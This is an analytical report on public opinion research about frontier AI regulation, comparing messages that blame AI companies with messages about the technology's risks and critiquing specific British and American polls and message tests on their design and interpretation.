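# Blaming AI companies or the technology: what public message tests show

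## What a message test measures, and what counts as blaming the company

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, known in the field as frontier AI. Campaigners and politicians who want stricter rules for these systems disagree about how to explain the danger to the public. Some blame the companies, while others describe what the technology itself could do. Advocacy groups, polling firms and academics, mostly in the United States and Britain, have tried to find out which explanation people respond to, usually through message tests, in which researchers show people arguments and record how they rate them or how their views differ afterwards.

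How people rate a message is easy to confuse with whether it changes their views. A person can agree strongly with an argument without changing their mind.

### Company arguments and technology arguments

In a company argument, the danger of AI comes from the conduct or motives of the firms and people building it, as in the made-up example "AI companies hide what they know about the risks". In a technology argument, the danger comes from what AI systems can do or become, whoever builds them, as in "AI systems may soon act in ways that nobody can control". One way to sort a message is to imagine that a scrupulous public laboratory had built the same system. The message is a technology argument if the danger would remain, and a company argument if it would mostly disappear.

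Real campaign material is often more pointed. *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*, a polling memo from the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, accuses the major AI companies of "massive lobbying spending" and of setting up phony coalitions to trick advocates. These accusations are about the companies' behaviour, whereas the question in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) about whether future AI systems could threaten human survival mentions no company.

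Company arguments contain at least three separate charges:

- the companies cannot be trusted, because they mislead people or will not keep their word on safety;
- they put profit first;
- they race recklessly, releasing systems before anyone understands them because a rival might get there sooner.

One of these charges can be true of a firm when the others are not. A firm might be greedy but open about it. The racing charge can apply even to a firm whose leaders are honest and care little for money, since the pressure comes from competitors. The remedies also differ. Outside inspection addresses a problem of trust, while addressing a race requires limits that bind every competitor at once.

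Many messages are hard to classify as arguments against the company or the technology. "AI is a tool of a rich elite" is worded as a claim about the technology, but it complains about who owns it, and the scrupulous laboratory would remove most of the problem. That puts it closer to a company argument. But it names no firm and makes none of the three charges directly, and "rich elite" may bring bankers or politicians to mind as readily as AI executives. Someone could agree with it because they dislike the rich, without having any view on AI. "Companies are racing to build machines they cannot control" combines the racing charge with a technology argument, so if it scores well, we can't tell which half was responsible.

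Survey questions can mislead in the same way. When Quinnipiac asked Americans what concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. This doesn't show that blaming companies works better than blaming the technology, because "humans" includes fraudsters, foreign armies and ordinary users, and we can't tell from the answers how many respondents had AI companies in mind.

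### What each design can show

In the simplest design, pollsters ask people whether they agree with a statement. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), from a commercial polling company, uses a long list of favourable statements about American AI companies, including that they are "upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products" and that their leaders are generally credible. A yes-or-no question works similarly. In a poll for Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology firms, 61% said that tech companies have too much influence in Washington, 19% said they do not, and 20% were unsure. Agreement shows how many people will accept a claim when a pollster presents it, but not whether they already believed it, whether they care, or whether it would change what they want done. Some people also tend to say yes to whatever they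 read, which inflates agreement with every statement on a list.

A forced-choice question asks people to pick which of two opposing statements is closer to their view. This removes the effect of people's tendency to agree with statements, and it reveals a preference that separate ratings can hide. However, the result depends on which alternative is offered. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters in which 52% called Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future and 47% chose big government. In 2019 the figures were 35% and 58%. This is a large shift in relative blame, but the poll compared Big Tech with government, so it cannot show whether blaming companies is more persuasive than blaming the technology.

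Forced-choice questions also work poorly when each option combines two claims. In Tech Oversight's poll, 54% chose the statement that the Trump administration is too close to the big technology firms and often puts what they want first, while 26% chose the statement that it is not too close and "makes decisions based on what's best for the country". Neither option fits a voter who thinks the administration is close to the industry and also acts for the country's good.

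Other pollsters ask how concerned people are about a list of dangers. This helps identify widespread worries but is a poor guide to small differences between them. Blue Rose Research (2026), which does polling and message research for Democrats, asked about losing a job, or having a family member lose one, within the next year. When the question included the words "because of artificial intelligence", 56% were concerned, compared with 52% without them. Concern about losing a job for any reason should be at least as high, since that includes losing one to AI. The four-point gap may be noise, or the mention of AI may itself have raised concern. Either way, a difference of that size between two items on a concern list is too small to base a campaign on. These questions also don't measure whom people hold responsible for the dangers.

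In a dial test, people move a slider continuously while a speech or video plays, and researchers average the positions into a second-by-second line. The line can show the phrase at which an audience's reaction improves or worsens, and separate lines for Democrats and Republicans can show where their reactions differ. The line also reflects reactions to the speaker's voice, the pictures and whatever came a moment earlier. If it climbs when the narrator attacks technology executives, that shows viewers enjoyed hearing the attack, but researchers need a different measurement to tell whether it changed their opinions.

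A randomised message experiment measures how much a message changes people's attitudes or actions. Participants are assigned by chance to see a message or to join a control group, which sees no message or reads about something unrelated. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, researchers can attribute a difference in their later answers to the message. The persuasion effect is the share of people holding an attitude, or taking an action, among those who saw the message, minus the share in the control group. An experiment that compares two messages without a control group can show which did better, but not whether either did better than no message.

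Experiments have their own weaknesses. Participants read a message that they might scroll past at home, usually answer within minutes, and often hear no reply from the other side. One paragraph also has to represent many possible arguments, so an argument blaming the company may lose to one blaming the technology simply because it is duller. The gap between attitudes and behaviour seems to be a smaller problem, at least for choosing between messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* draws on 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation and finds that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This supports using attitudes to pick the better message, but a five-point change in opinion may not produce a five-point change in votes.

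Experiments need large samples, so campaigners would save money if they could use ratings instead. Persuasion researchers disagree about whether they can. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41, after correcting for measurement error, between how effective people judge messages to be and their attitudes. It concluded that such judgements are of real value in designing campaigns. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) rejects that inference, arguing that correlations between individuals' ratings and their attitudes cannot show that the better-rated message is the more effective one. The objection is sound. People who already agree with an argument tend to find it convincing, so ratings and attitudes could correlate for every message in a test even if no message had changed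 anyone's mind. The same correlations are also compatible with any ranking of the messages by effectiveness.

Wording, sampling and timing affect all of these designs. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, warns in *What does the public think about AI* that results on this subject depend heavily on all three.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a researcher randomly assigns 3,000 people to three groups of 1,000. The control group reads nothing. The second group reads a company statement, "AI companies put profit ahead of safety", and the third reads a technology statement, "AI systems can deceive the people testing them". Everyone then says whether they support a law requiring independent safety tests. Finally, people in the control group say whether they believe each statement.

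| Invented figures | Company statement | Technology statement |
|---|---|---|
| Already believe it (control group) | 76% | 35% |
| Agree after reading it | 80% | 55% |
| Newly convinced | 4 points | 20 points |
| Support the law, control group | 60% | 60% |
| Support the law after reading | 62% | 70% |
| Persuasion effect | 2 points | 10 points |

The table assumes that half of the people newly convinced by a statement switch from not supporting the law to supporting it. More people agree with the company statement than with its rival, 80% to 55%. But its persuasion effect is only a fifth as large, because 76% already agreed with it before reading it. With groups of 1,000, sampling error on each effect is about four points either way, so the researcher could not be sure that the company statement had any effect.

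Let *b* be the share who believed the statement beforehand, *a* the share who agree after reading it, and *s* the share of new believers who switch to supporting the law. Then the persuasion effect is *s*(*a* − *b*). A poll that reports only agreement gives *a* but leaves out *b* and *s*.

However, a message can also work by reminding people of something they already believe, so that it weighs more when they judge a law. Let *r* be the share of existing believers whom the reminder moves to support the law. The effect becomes *s*(*a* − *b*) + *rb*, which now favors the company statement because so many people already believe it. If *r* is the same for both statements, the company statement has a larger effect than its rival once *r* passes roughly one in five. An argument can therefore still work when many people already believe it, but agreement doesn't measure how well it works, because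 agreement includes neither *s* nor *r*.

### How far the public already distrusts AI company leaders

In late 2026 the invented 76% is close to the real level of distrust in the United States. In the Quinnipiac poll of 30 September, 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, an opinion article that TIME published on 21 October, likewise wrote that most American voters do not trust these leaders to decide in society's best interests. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a daily question of 13 November, asked about the leaders of "major AI companies" without mentioning any firm, risk or misdeed. A question in that form measures the leaders' general reputation before people hear a company argument.

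The level of trust a poll finds depends on the wording and on who answers. Ludwig (2026), in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, reports a November survey by the Pew Research Center in which 33% of adults had confidence in tech leaders, the lowest share for any group in the survey. "Tech leaders" is a wider category than the heads of AI firms. Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust*, describes a poll by CNBC and Generation Lab in which majorities distrusted all nine industry figures listed, from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Palantir's Alex Karp. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, makes clear that the respondents were all between 18 and 34, so these results do not describe the whole public. Nadella's 65% distrust and 35% trust also add up to 100%, so the results apparently have no separate category for people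 who had never heard of him.

A year earlier, in November 2025, Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters for a progressive advocacy group, found that 70% did not trust the companies developing AI to give safety adequate priority. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people in Britain have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

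Suppose a campaign group tests the statement "the leaders of AI companies cannot be trusted" and 74% of Americans agree. That result would be consistent with a persuasion effect of zero, because Quinnipiac found the same percentage without any message, but the group would probably announce that its message was powerful.

Technology arguments do not necessarily have more room to persuade than arguments about the companies. They seem to on general favourability, since Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) put AI at 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable in early October, far better than its makers fare on trust. But people can view AI favourably and still fear its future effects. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, almost the same share that distrusts the companies' leaders,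 so a statement about human extinction may face the same ceiling as one about dishonest executives.

The two may differ in how readily they come to mind. When Fox News pollsters asked voters how they felt about AI, 10% said they were afraid or that it was dangerous, and smaller numbers mentioned jobs or the potential for abuse. None of the published categories concerned the companies. The companies do come up in longer conversations. YouGov had an AI interviewer talk to Americans about the technology, and 32% discussed corporate responsibility, a theme that included profit motives, though the participants were not a representative sample. If distrust of AI companies is widespread but seldom the first thing people think of, an argument about the companies could work by reminding people of it, and only an experiment with a control group would detect that effect.

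The averages also hide a party gap. In the Demand Progress poll, 78% of Democrats distrusted the companies on safety, as did 75% of independents and 58% of Republicans. Axios (2026) reported on a reputation survey it runs with the Harris Poll, whose chief executive, John Gerzema, said that the AI firms in the survey other than Anthropic had "all shifted to the right". So the people a company argument could still convince are disproportionately Republicans, and some of them may resist it because they like these firms. A high national agreement figure could come almost entirely from voters who already agreed before hearing the message.

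## The UK AI Compass: messages about companies against a message about runaway AI

In late 2025 two research organisations, Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, played British adults five short recordings about AI. Three blamed companies for a harm, one warned that AI could escape human control, and one promised growth. The same people rated all five, so the results allow a rough comparison of company arguments with a technology argument. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion than the scores support. It says that the best messages name a responsible party, a concrete harm and a clear remedy, and that campaigners should never present AI itself as the one doing the harm.

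YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults online between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The researchers recruited extra Black and Asian respondents and extra voters from closely fought constituencies, then weighted the sample to match the adult population. They gave a weight of zero to people who withheld their ethnicity or education, which left 2,774 respondents. The stated margin of error is plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of about 1,300 would have the same margin, so the weighting reduced precision considerably. In April 2026 Stone, Diffusion's executive director, moderated five online focus groups with a total of 48 participants.

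The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the work. Stone writes that the foundation had no role in the design, analysis or conclusions, although Diffusion's summary page, *The UK wants AI built for us, not over us*, describes the survey as a partnership with it. Diffusion also has a position of its own, since it addresses its recommendations to people who could bring about tighter regulation, but it labels its strategic advice separately from its survey findings.

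### Six attitude groups

Stone divides the public into six groups using latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds people who answer many questions in similar ways. The questions covered worry and excitement about AI, trust, the pace of change, and who stands to gain.

| Group | Share of adults | Concerned about AI's future | Expect AI to benefit mainly the wealthiest households and corporations |
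|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% | 88% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% | 86% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% | 63% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 62% | 49% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 46% | 61% |
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 27% | 52% |

The groups also differed in how they intended to vote. Among Pragmatic Sceptics, who are well educated and use AI heavily, 40% chose the left-wing Green Party. Among Disengaged Traditionalists, most of whom are over 55 and have never tried an AI tool, 40% chose Reform UK, the right-wing populist party led by Nigel Farage. Alarmed Populists were split, with 28% for the Greens and 25% for Reform.

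Beliefs about who gains from AI helped to define these groups, so some were bound to like attacks on the rich more than others. If Alarmed Populists rate such an attack far higher than Market Optimists do, the gap partly reflects the answers that put them in different groups.

### The five recordings

The Copyright message opens with British artists and writers who live off their work. It then accuses "US tech firms led by billionaires" of taking copyrighted material to train AI without permission or payment, and adds, "That's not progress, it's robbery." The proposed remedy is to require AI companies to get consent and pay.

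In the Workers message, the narrator praises the working people who kept the country running in factories, docks and high streets. The narrator then casts companies as the villain, saying that "global corporations want to replace UK workers with AI" and move the money they make overseas, and adds, "I call it selling out." The narrator concludes that the government should give workers and unions a say in how automation happens.

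In the Independent Regulator message, the narrator says large companies want to "bolt risky AI tools", without proper oversight, onto the systems that handle wages, pensions and doctors' appointments. The narrator asks for legal powers for the AI Security Institute to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. The institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models but can't compel companies to do anything.

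The Long-term message mentions no company. According to the script, AI could surpass human intelligence, make unpredictable decisions, design bioweapons and enable terrorism, until people lose "the ability to step in". The message calls for the government to build safeguards that keep AI under human control. The last recording, Innovation and Growth, blames neither companies nor AI. It promises faster health care and thriving small businesses under clear rules and less red tape.

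Copyright is an argument against companies, because there would be no complaint if a public laboratory had trained the same system and paid the artists. Workers is harder to classify. The "global corporations" that replace their staff are employers who buy AI and may not have helped build it, and many of the jobs would still go if a public laboratory supplied the software. Independent Regulator combines careless companies with faulty machines. So only Copyright is clearly an argument against AI developers, and its complaint is that they take people's creative work. None of the five recordings includes the charge that developers mislead the public about safety or race recklessly, the charges that matter most in debates about frontier AI.

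### Two sets of scores

While each recording played, respondents moved a slider between 0 and 100. It started at 50, or neutral, and they had to move it at least once every two seconds. Afterwards they separately rated the message's persuasiveness, also out of 100. The five recordings played in random order, which stops any one from benefiting overall by coming first or last.

Every respondent heard every message, so there was no control group and the scores don't measure how much the messages changed people's views. The survey used random assignment for questions that mentioned American or Chinese AI, but not for these recordings. The later rating is a judgement of how persuasive a message is, and persuasion researchers disagree about whether such ratings are useful for choosing between messages.

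| | Copyright | Independent Regulator | Workers | Long-term | Innovation and Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Later rating, everyone** | 75.4 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 67.1 |
| Alarmed Populists | 84 | 79 | 79 | 77 | 61 |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 83 | 77 | 77 | 71 | 66 |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 69 |
| Uncertain Middle | 66 | 61 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| Hopeful Regulators | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
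| Market Optimists | 70 | 69 | 65 | 68 | 75 |
| **Average on the dial, everyone (approximate)** | 61 | 60 | 59 | 54 | 65 |

The bottom row weights each group's published dial average by the group's size.

In the later ratings, all three messages that blame companies scored higher than the one about runaway AI. Copyright had a clear lead of five points, and the other two led by 2.3 and 1.8 points. Stone gives no standard errors for the ratings. If the difference between one person's scores for two messages has a standard deviation of 25 points, a sample with the precision of 1,300 people measures the average difference to within about 1.4 points. On that assumption, the Workers message's lead over Long-term is probably real, but very small for two such different arguments.

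Most of that lead comes from two groups in which almost nine in ten people already expected AI to benefit mainly the wealthy. Pragmatic Sceptics rated Workers about six points above Long-term, and Alarmed Populists rated it nearly three points higher. Among the other four groups, who make up nearly two-thirds of the public, the average lead was about half a point, and Market Optimists preferred Long-term. Copyright did better than Workers, beating Long-term in every group, though by only two or three points outside the two most anxious groups.

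The messages ranked differently on the dial, where Innovation and Growth had the highest average and Long-term the lowest. Stone's recommendations to campaigners give 75.4 for Copyright and 72.2 for Workers as dial averages, but those figures are the later ratings. Both messages averaged about 60 on the dial, below the message that blamed nobody.

Long-term scored poorly on the dial from the start. Ten seconds in, it was at 53.9, while the other four were between 61.4 and 62.5. It ended the script at 66.1, again the lowest. At one point the average for the whole sample dropped to 49.7. Stone places this dip after the recording had ended, but that is hard to reconcile with a chart that shows every group finishing between 64 and 69. The dip may have come during the list of dangers.

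But Long-term also recovered the most, with a later rating about 16 points above its dial average, compared with roughly 15 for Copyright and 14 for Workers. In the published figures, Long-term had the most consistent improvement across the groups, gaining at least nine points in each. It also had the largest jump among the Uncertain Middle, where it gained nine points and Workers gained seven. Stone credits Workers with both. The dial and the later rating use different scales, so a gain of 16 points doesn't mean that people changed their minds by that amount. Still, the gain is evidence against the view that the message about runaway AI simply failed to reach people.

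Stone acknowledges the recovery but still considers the weak dial scores a serious limitation for political communication. How serious it is depends on how people encounter the message. Someone half-listening to a broadcast may take in only the first ten seconds, whereas someone reading a leaflet or talking to a canvasser has time to think. The focus groups give Stone's view some support. One participant called the warning "scaremongering", and another thought that people could always switch the AI off. But these comments came from a few people in one session, four months after the survey.

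### What the dips on the dial mean

The patriotic opening of the Workers message lifted the average by 12 points in ten seconds. Scores fell when the narrator turned to the global corporations, reaching lows of 48.9 among Disengaged Traditionalists and 47.5 among the Uncertain Middle, both below neutral.

Stone describes this as "the villain section working as intended", because listeners were expressing opposition to what the corporations wanted to do. That may be right, since people who hear that someone plans to take their job might well push a slider down. But they might also do so because they find the accusation exaggerated or dislike the tone. The scale doesn't settle the question, because Stone describes it in one place as a measure of persuasiveness and in others as a measure of approval or support. If it measures persuasiveness, a low score should mean that the passage was unconvincing.

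Stone reads low scores differently for the Long-term message, taking the lower scores of Alarmed Populists, Disengaged Traditionalists and the Uncertain Middle as a sign that they felt less concern. But if a low score means alarm about job losses, it could also mean alarm about bioweapons, and if it means indifference to bioweapons, it could also mean indifference to greedy corporations. Because Stone's reading changes between the messages, almost any trace would have confirmed that messages about villains work and messages about runaway AI don't.

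Most of the traces fit a simpler account, in which people moved the slider down when they heard about a problem and up when they heard about a solution. In the Independent Regulator message, every group's score rose by 11 to 18 points once the narrator proposed a regulator with real powers. Scores for the Workers message also recovered during its remedy. About half the words in the Long-term script describe dangers and only one sentence describes the remedy, so this account predicts a low average whether or not the script mentions a company.

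The "robbery" line in Copyright is the best evidence from the dial in favor of attacking companies. The average rose by 11.6 points in the eight seconds around that line, the steepest climb in any of the five recordings. But the accusation is only five words long, and a speaker at an ordinary pace says about twenty words in eight seconds. Part of the climb may therefore be a response to the next sentence, which contains the remedy.

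The focus groups also show why a rising line on the dial is a poor guide on its own. The opening of the Workers message produced a fast early rise, but five of nine participants in two later sessions objected to it. One felt that it was written about people like her and not for them, and another thought that Reform would use the same patriotic framing more effectively.

### Does naming a culprit explain the ranking?

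According to Stone, messages work best when they say who is responsible, describe a concrete harm and propose a specific solution. Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, the web edition of the study, presents this as a principle for campaigners and notes that the Innovation and Growth message, which names no one, came last. But the Long-term message also names no one, and it came within two points of the Workers message.

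Five messages are too few to show which feature of a message affects its score. Suppose the score is the sum of *t*, the appeal of the message's topic, *a*, the benefit of naming an actor, and *r*, the benefit of a clear remedy. Each message has its own topic, so there are five unknown values of *t* in addition to *a* and *r*. The five scores are therefore compatible with any value of *a*, including zero.

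The topics differ in appeal. In a separate set of forced-choice questions, 70% wanted restrictions on the use of copyrighted material to train AI, and 17% wanted companies to have access to it. A recording in favour of such a popular policy should do well whether or not it mentions billionaires. But popularity doesn't fully explain the result, because even more people (78% to 10%) wanted the government to have powers to investigate and halt risky systems, and the message on that subject came second. Something else about Copyright helped it, which could be the billionaires, the sympathetic artists, or the familiar idea that taking things without paying is theft.

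The Long-term message warned of bioweapons and AI control of nuclear weapons, which were among the risks that respondents feared but thought relatively unlikely. People may have rated the message lower for that reason, and blaming a company would not necessarily make the dangers seem more likely.

Stone is also inconsistent about which messages have the recommended structure. In the advice to campaigners, Stone criticises the existential risk message, Long-term, for lacking a named actor, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. But in discussing the dial results, Stone calls Innovation and Growth the only message without the pattern of "values, villain, vision", which would mean that Long-term has it, presumably with AI as the villain. If so, a message with the recommended structure came fourth.

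An experiment could separate these explanations. One randomly chosen group would hear the Copyright message as written, and another would hear it without the billionaires and their firms but with the artists and the remedy. Two more groups would hear the Long-term message, one with a sentence blaming the companies that build the systems and one without it. Comparing versions of the same message would hold the topic constant. A control group would show whether any version changes views about regulation.

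Stone's explanation of why naming an opponent should help comes from the focus groups. Stone traced 282 chains of reasoning in the transcripts, each leading from something a participant mentioned to the value at stake. Chains that began with "the rich and powerful" tended to come from participants who thought institutions could still act, while those that began with AI or ChatGPT tended to come from participants who had given up. The resulting advice is to give people an opponent, so that dread becomes a demand for action. But only 9 of the 48 participants counted as resigned and 13 as ready for action, with the rest in between. Stone did the sorting and used an AI model to cross-check the coding of the chains. Causation may also run the other way. People who believe politics can work may be more willing to talk about powerful opponents, in which case naming an opponent would not help those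 who have given up.

### "Wealth" and "takeover"

The survey compares a "wealth" argument with a "takeover" argument, but the takeover is by billionaires and corporations rather than by AI. The comparison therefore doesn't test blaming companies against blaming the technology. Both arguments begin with the need to rein in "the unchecked power of the billionaires and wealthy corporations" who use technologies like AI. In the wealth version, they use these technologies to "expand their fortunes", harming millions of people's jobs and wages. In the takeover version, they use them to "take over and control too many aspects of our lives and our country".

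Respondents chose between one of these statements and another that favoured supporting the businesses, engineers and scientists behind such technologies, for the sake of the economy and national security. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share who wanted to rein in the billionaires and the second is the share who preferred to support business.

| Group | Wealth version | Takeover version |
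|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 91% – 7% | 85% – 9% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 77% – 15% | 81% – 12% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 68% – 23% | 66% – 24% |
| Uncertain Middle | 55% – 20% | 55% – 22% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 44% – 52% | 41% – 48% |
| Market Optimists | 31% – 66% | 42% – 55% |

Among Alarmed Populists, the wealth message did better than takeover, by 91% to 85%, although Stone writes that takeover slightly outperforms wealth among the most populist groups. Takeover's biggest advantage, 11 points, came among Market Optimists, the least populist group. If half the sample saw each version, as the label "A/B testing" suggests, each percentage is based on roughly 150 to 330 people, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Weighted by group size, support is about 63% for wealth and 64% for takeover.

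Overall, accusing billionaires of enriching themselves did about as well with this audience as accusing them of seizing control. Neither version says that AI could act on its own, so the result doesn't show how an argument about the technology would have done.

### Questions asked twice

In another part of the survey, respondents answered the same questions before and after seeing what Stone calls "AI company favourability information". Some answers changed, though the information may not have caused this. The lead for restricting the use of copyrighted material rose from 42 to 52 points, and the lead for government powers over risky AI systems rose from 57 to 62. The importance people attached to human oversight of decisions rose in all six groups, by 3 to 16 points, and most among the Uncertain Middle. Trust in decisions made by AI hardly changed.

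Stone doesn't show what the information was or report results for a group that answered twice without seeing it. People may answer differently the second time because they have had longer to think, or because of other material in the survey. On each of the six policy questions, fewer people were unsure the second time, which fits either explanation.

The question on a national digital identity scheme is a useful check because it has much less to do with the reputation of AI companies. Opposition to the scheme gained five points on support, the same as the gain for government powers over AI. This suggests that much of the movement on AI would have happened without the information, but it doesn't rule out an effect, because the AI question had less room to rise. The study's main results put the lead for government powers at 68 points, which is higher than both the first and the second reading,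 and Stone doesn't explain why.

### The billionaires question

In a finding about party voters, Stone reports that 63.5% preferred to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" and 27.1% preferred to "encourage and support business and engineers to drive growth". Diffusion's web edition breaks the answers down by voting intention.

| | Conservative | Reform UK | Labour | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
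| Rein in billionaires | 47% | 55% | 62% | 90% |
| Support business | 49% | 34% | 31% | 6% |
| Not sure | 4% | 11% | 7% | 4% |

Stone concludes from this that presenting AI regulation as a way to rein in the power of technology billionaires is the only approach tested that bridges the divide between Greens and Reform.

The question as quoted doesn't mention AI, technology companies or regulation. Someone thinking of newspaper owners, property developers or party donors could pick the first option without thinking about AI. But the quotation is probably shortened, because the overall result is almost the same as in the wealth and takeover comparison, and one of Stone's charts shows only the opening words of those statements. If respondents saw the full versions, they read about "technologies like artificial intelligence" as something that billionaires and wealthy corporations use.

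Even the full versions don't fully support the claim, because they don't propose a law or single out the people who build AI. Diffusion's summary page reports that 63.5% want to rein in "the US tech billionaires behind AI", but neither version of the question uses that phrase. The page also gives the Labour figure as 73%, while the full study gives 62%.

The two options also aren't opposites, since a voter can want billionaires to have less power and engineers to have more support.

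The argument for reining in billionaires leans left but has substantial support on the right. With each party weighted by its support in the survey, about 77% of Green and Labour voters favoured it, compared with about 53% of Reform and Conservative voters. It led by 21 points among Reform voters, which is notable for a party of the right, but it is less certain that a majority of them favoured it, because the margin of error for a subgroup of that size is about six points. Conservatives were evenly divided.

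Some of that support may depend on leaving the billionaires unnamed. Elon Musk owns an AI company and is probably the best-known technology billionaire, and 44% of Reform voters viewed him favourably, compared with 3% of Green voters. The survey did not test a message that named him. Stone advises politicians to save the phrase "US tech billionaires" for when they need to turn soft agreement into active support, but the survey did not measure whether the phrase does that.

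Another survey question with broad appeal asked people to choose between strong laws that force companies to make AI safe and trusting companies to innovate responsibly. Respondents chose strong laws by 85% to 10%, even though most doubted that the government could control AI. Strong laws had a majority in all six attitude groups, from 96% of Alarmed Populists to 69% of Market Optimists, whereas reining in billionaires lost among Hopeful Regulators and Market Optimists. Among Disengaged Traditionalists, the group most inclined to vote Reform, 90% chose strong laws and about two-thirds chose to rein in billionaires.

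## Navigator Research: technology executives as a "corrupt elite"

In the summer of 2026 Navigator Research, an American polling project, asked voters whether technology executives are part of a corrupt elite or successful entrepreneurs. 65% chose the corrupt elite and 22% chose successful entrepreneurs. The question resembles the British one about reining in billionaires, but the accusation in it is much more serious. The same survey tested messages about particular harms, so it is also somewhat relevant to whether campaigners should attack executives' character or describe what their products do to people.

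### The sponsor and the sample

Navigator Research's *Our Mission* lists pollsters from three firms that work for Democrats: Global Strategy Group, GBAO and Impact Research. It describes the project as a source of opinion research and "messaging guidance" without mentioning a party. Global Strategy Group's *Nick Gourevitch*, a profile of one of those pollsters, says that Navigator gives this guidance to Democrats. In late 2025, Navigator's advisory committee included people from the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, and from the Planned Parenthood Action Fund, which campaigns for abortion rights. Navigator's leaning probably influenced which messages the pollsters tested, though it doesn't make their numbers wrong.

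Impact Research surveyed 1,500 likely voters in 67 congressional districts between 23 June and 1 July 2026 (Hamberg, 2026, *High Costs Raise Worries in the Battleground*). It texted people a link to the questionnaire and checked respondents against the voter file. Navigator Research's *About Us* calls the districts in this series closely divided, although the July sample included some that Donald Trump had won by more than ten points. The stated margin of error, ±2.5 points, is that of a simple random sample of 1,500. It does not account for possible differences between people who answer political texts and people who ignore them.

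Voters in these districts disliked every kind of technology company in the survey. Boudreau (2026), in *Big Tech is a Big No in the Battleground*, reports unfavourable ratings of 65% for AI companies, 66% for "Big Tech" and 76% for social media companies. Among Republicans, 77% viewed social media companies unfavourably, so there was no sign of a party gap on those firms. Boudreau says that a majority of independents viewed AI companies unfavourably, but says only that Republicans were more negative than positive about them. Another 21% of independents could not rate AI companies.

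### What the statement contains

The statement that 65% chose is about "Big Tech, social media, and AI CEOs". It makes at least six claims about them:

- they belong to an elite;
- that elite is corrupt;
- their products are harmful;
- their products are addictive;
- they use the profits to manipulate politics;
- they enrich themselves "at everyone else's expense".

The alternative called them "successful entrepreneurs" who have built products that "people genuinely want", created jobs and driven innovation. The remaining 13% chose neither.

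The statement makes six claims about each of three kinds of executive, and a respondent needed to accept only enough of them to prefer it to the other statement. A parent who thinks Instagram harms teenagers, and has never thought about AI, would probably choose it. So would someone who thinks AI companies are buying politicians. The survey counts both as the same answer. The two statements can also both be true, since people can want an addictive product, and an executive can create jobs while corrupting politics. Some voters may have chosen the critical statement mainly because the alternative sounds like company advertising.

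It's also unclear how much of the 65% agreement was about AI. "Addictive" is a more familiar complaint about social media than about AI, and social media was the industry these voters disliked most. Yet Navigator Research's August 2026 report, *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It*, says that 65% agreed that "AI CEOs" are part of a corrupt elite. It leaves out the other two kinds of executive, and so presents a result about the technology industry as one about AI.

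Many respondents may not have been able to picture the head of a specialist AI company. In a national Navigator Research poll in October, 65% were unfamiliar with Sam Altman of OpenAI and 83% with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Far more people had an opinion of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who control both social media platforms and AI developers. Among Republicans, Musk's favourable rating was 31 points higher than his unfavourable rating, while Zuckerberg's was 12 points lower. A Republican's answer to the corrupt-elite question could therefore depend on which of the two came to mind.

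The August report names Musk, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the investor Peter Thiel as examples of unpopular "AI leaders". It supports the point with quotations from focus groups on other subjects, including two complaints that were not about AI. A woman in New Hampshire wanted Bezos, Musk and Zuckerberg to pay more tax, and a man in North Carolina doubted whether Musk had "our best interest in hand" after joining Trump's circle.

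The statement mainly accuses the executives of greed and political manipulation. It doesn't accuse them of misleading the public about the risks of their systems or of racing to release them, though both charges are important in debates about frontier AI.

A better test would randomly assign each respondent to judge either AI executives or social media executives, using a statement with or without the words "harmful, addictive products". Comparing the groups would show how much of the 65% depends on the type of executive and how much on those words.

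### Influence in Washington, by party

In the battleground survey, 67% said technology companies have a lot of influence over decisions in Washington. The August report also cites an April national survey of 1,000 registered voters, in which 34% said technology and AI companies have too much influence over politics. Much of the gap comes from how the questions were asked. The battleground survey asked about one industry, while the April survey asked people to pick up to three from a list of ten. Someone who thinks technology companies have too much influence, but is more worried about oil companies, banks and insurers, would not be counted in the 34%.

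The April survey is useful mainly for comparing parties. The table gives some results from Navigator Research's *Influence on Politics* (2026). MAGA Republicans are those who say they support Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement. Billionaire CEOs were on a separate list, from which people could pick up to four groups.

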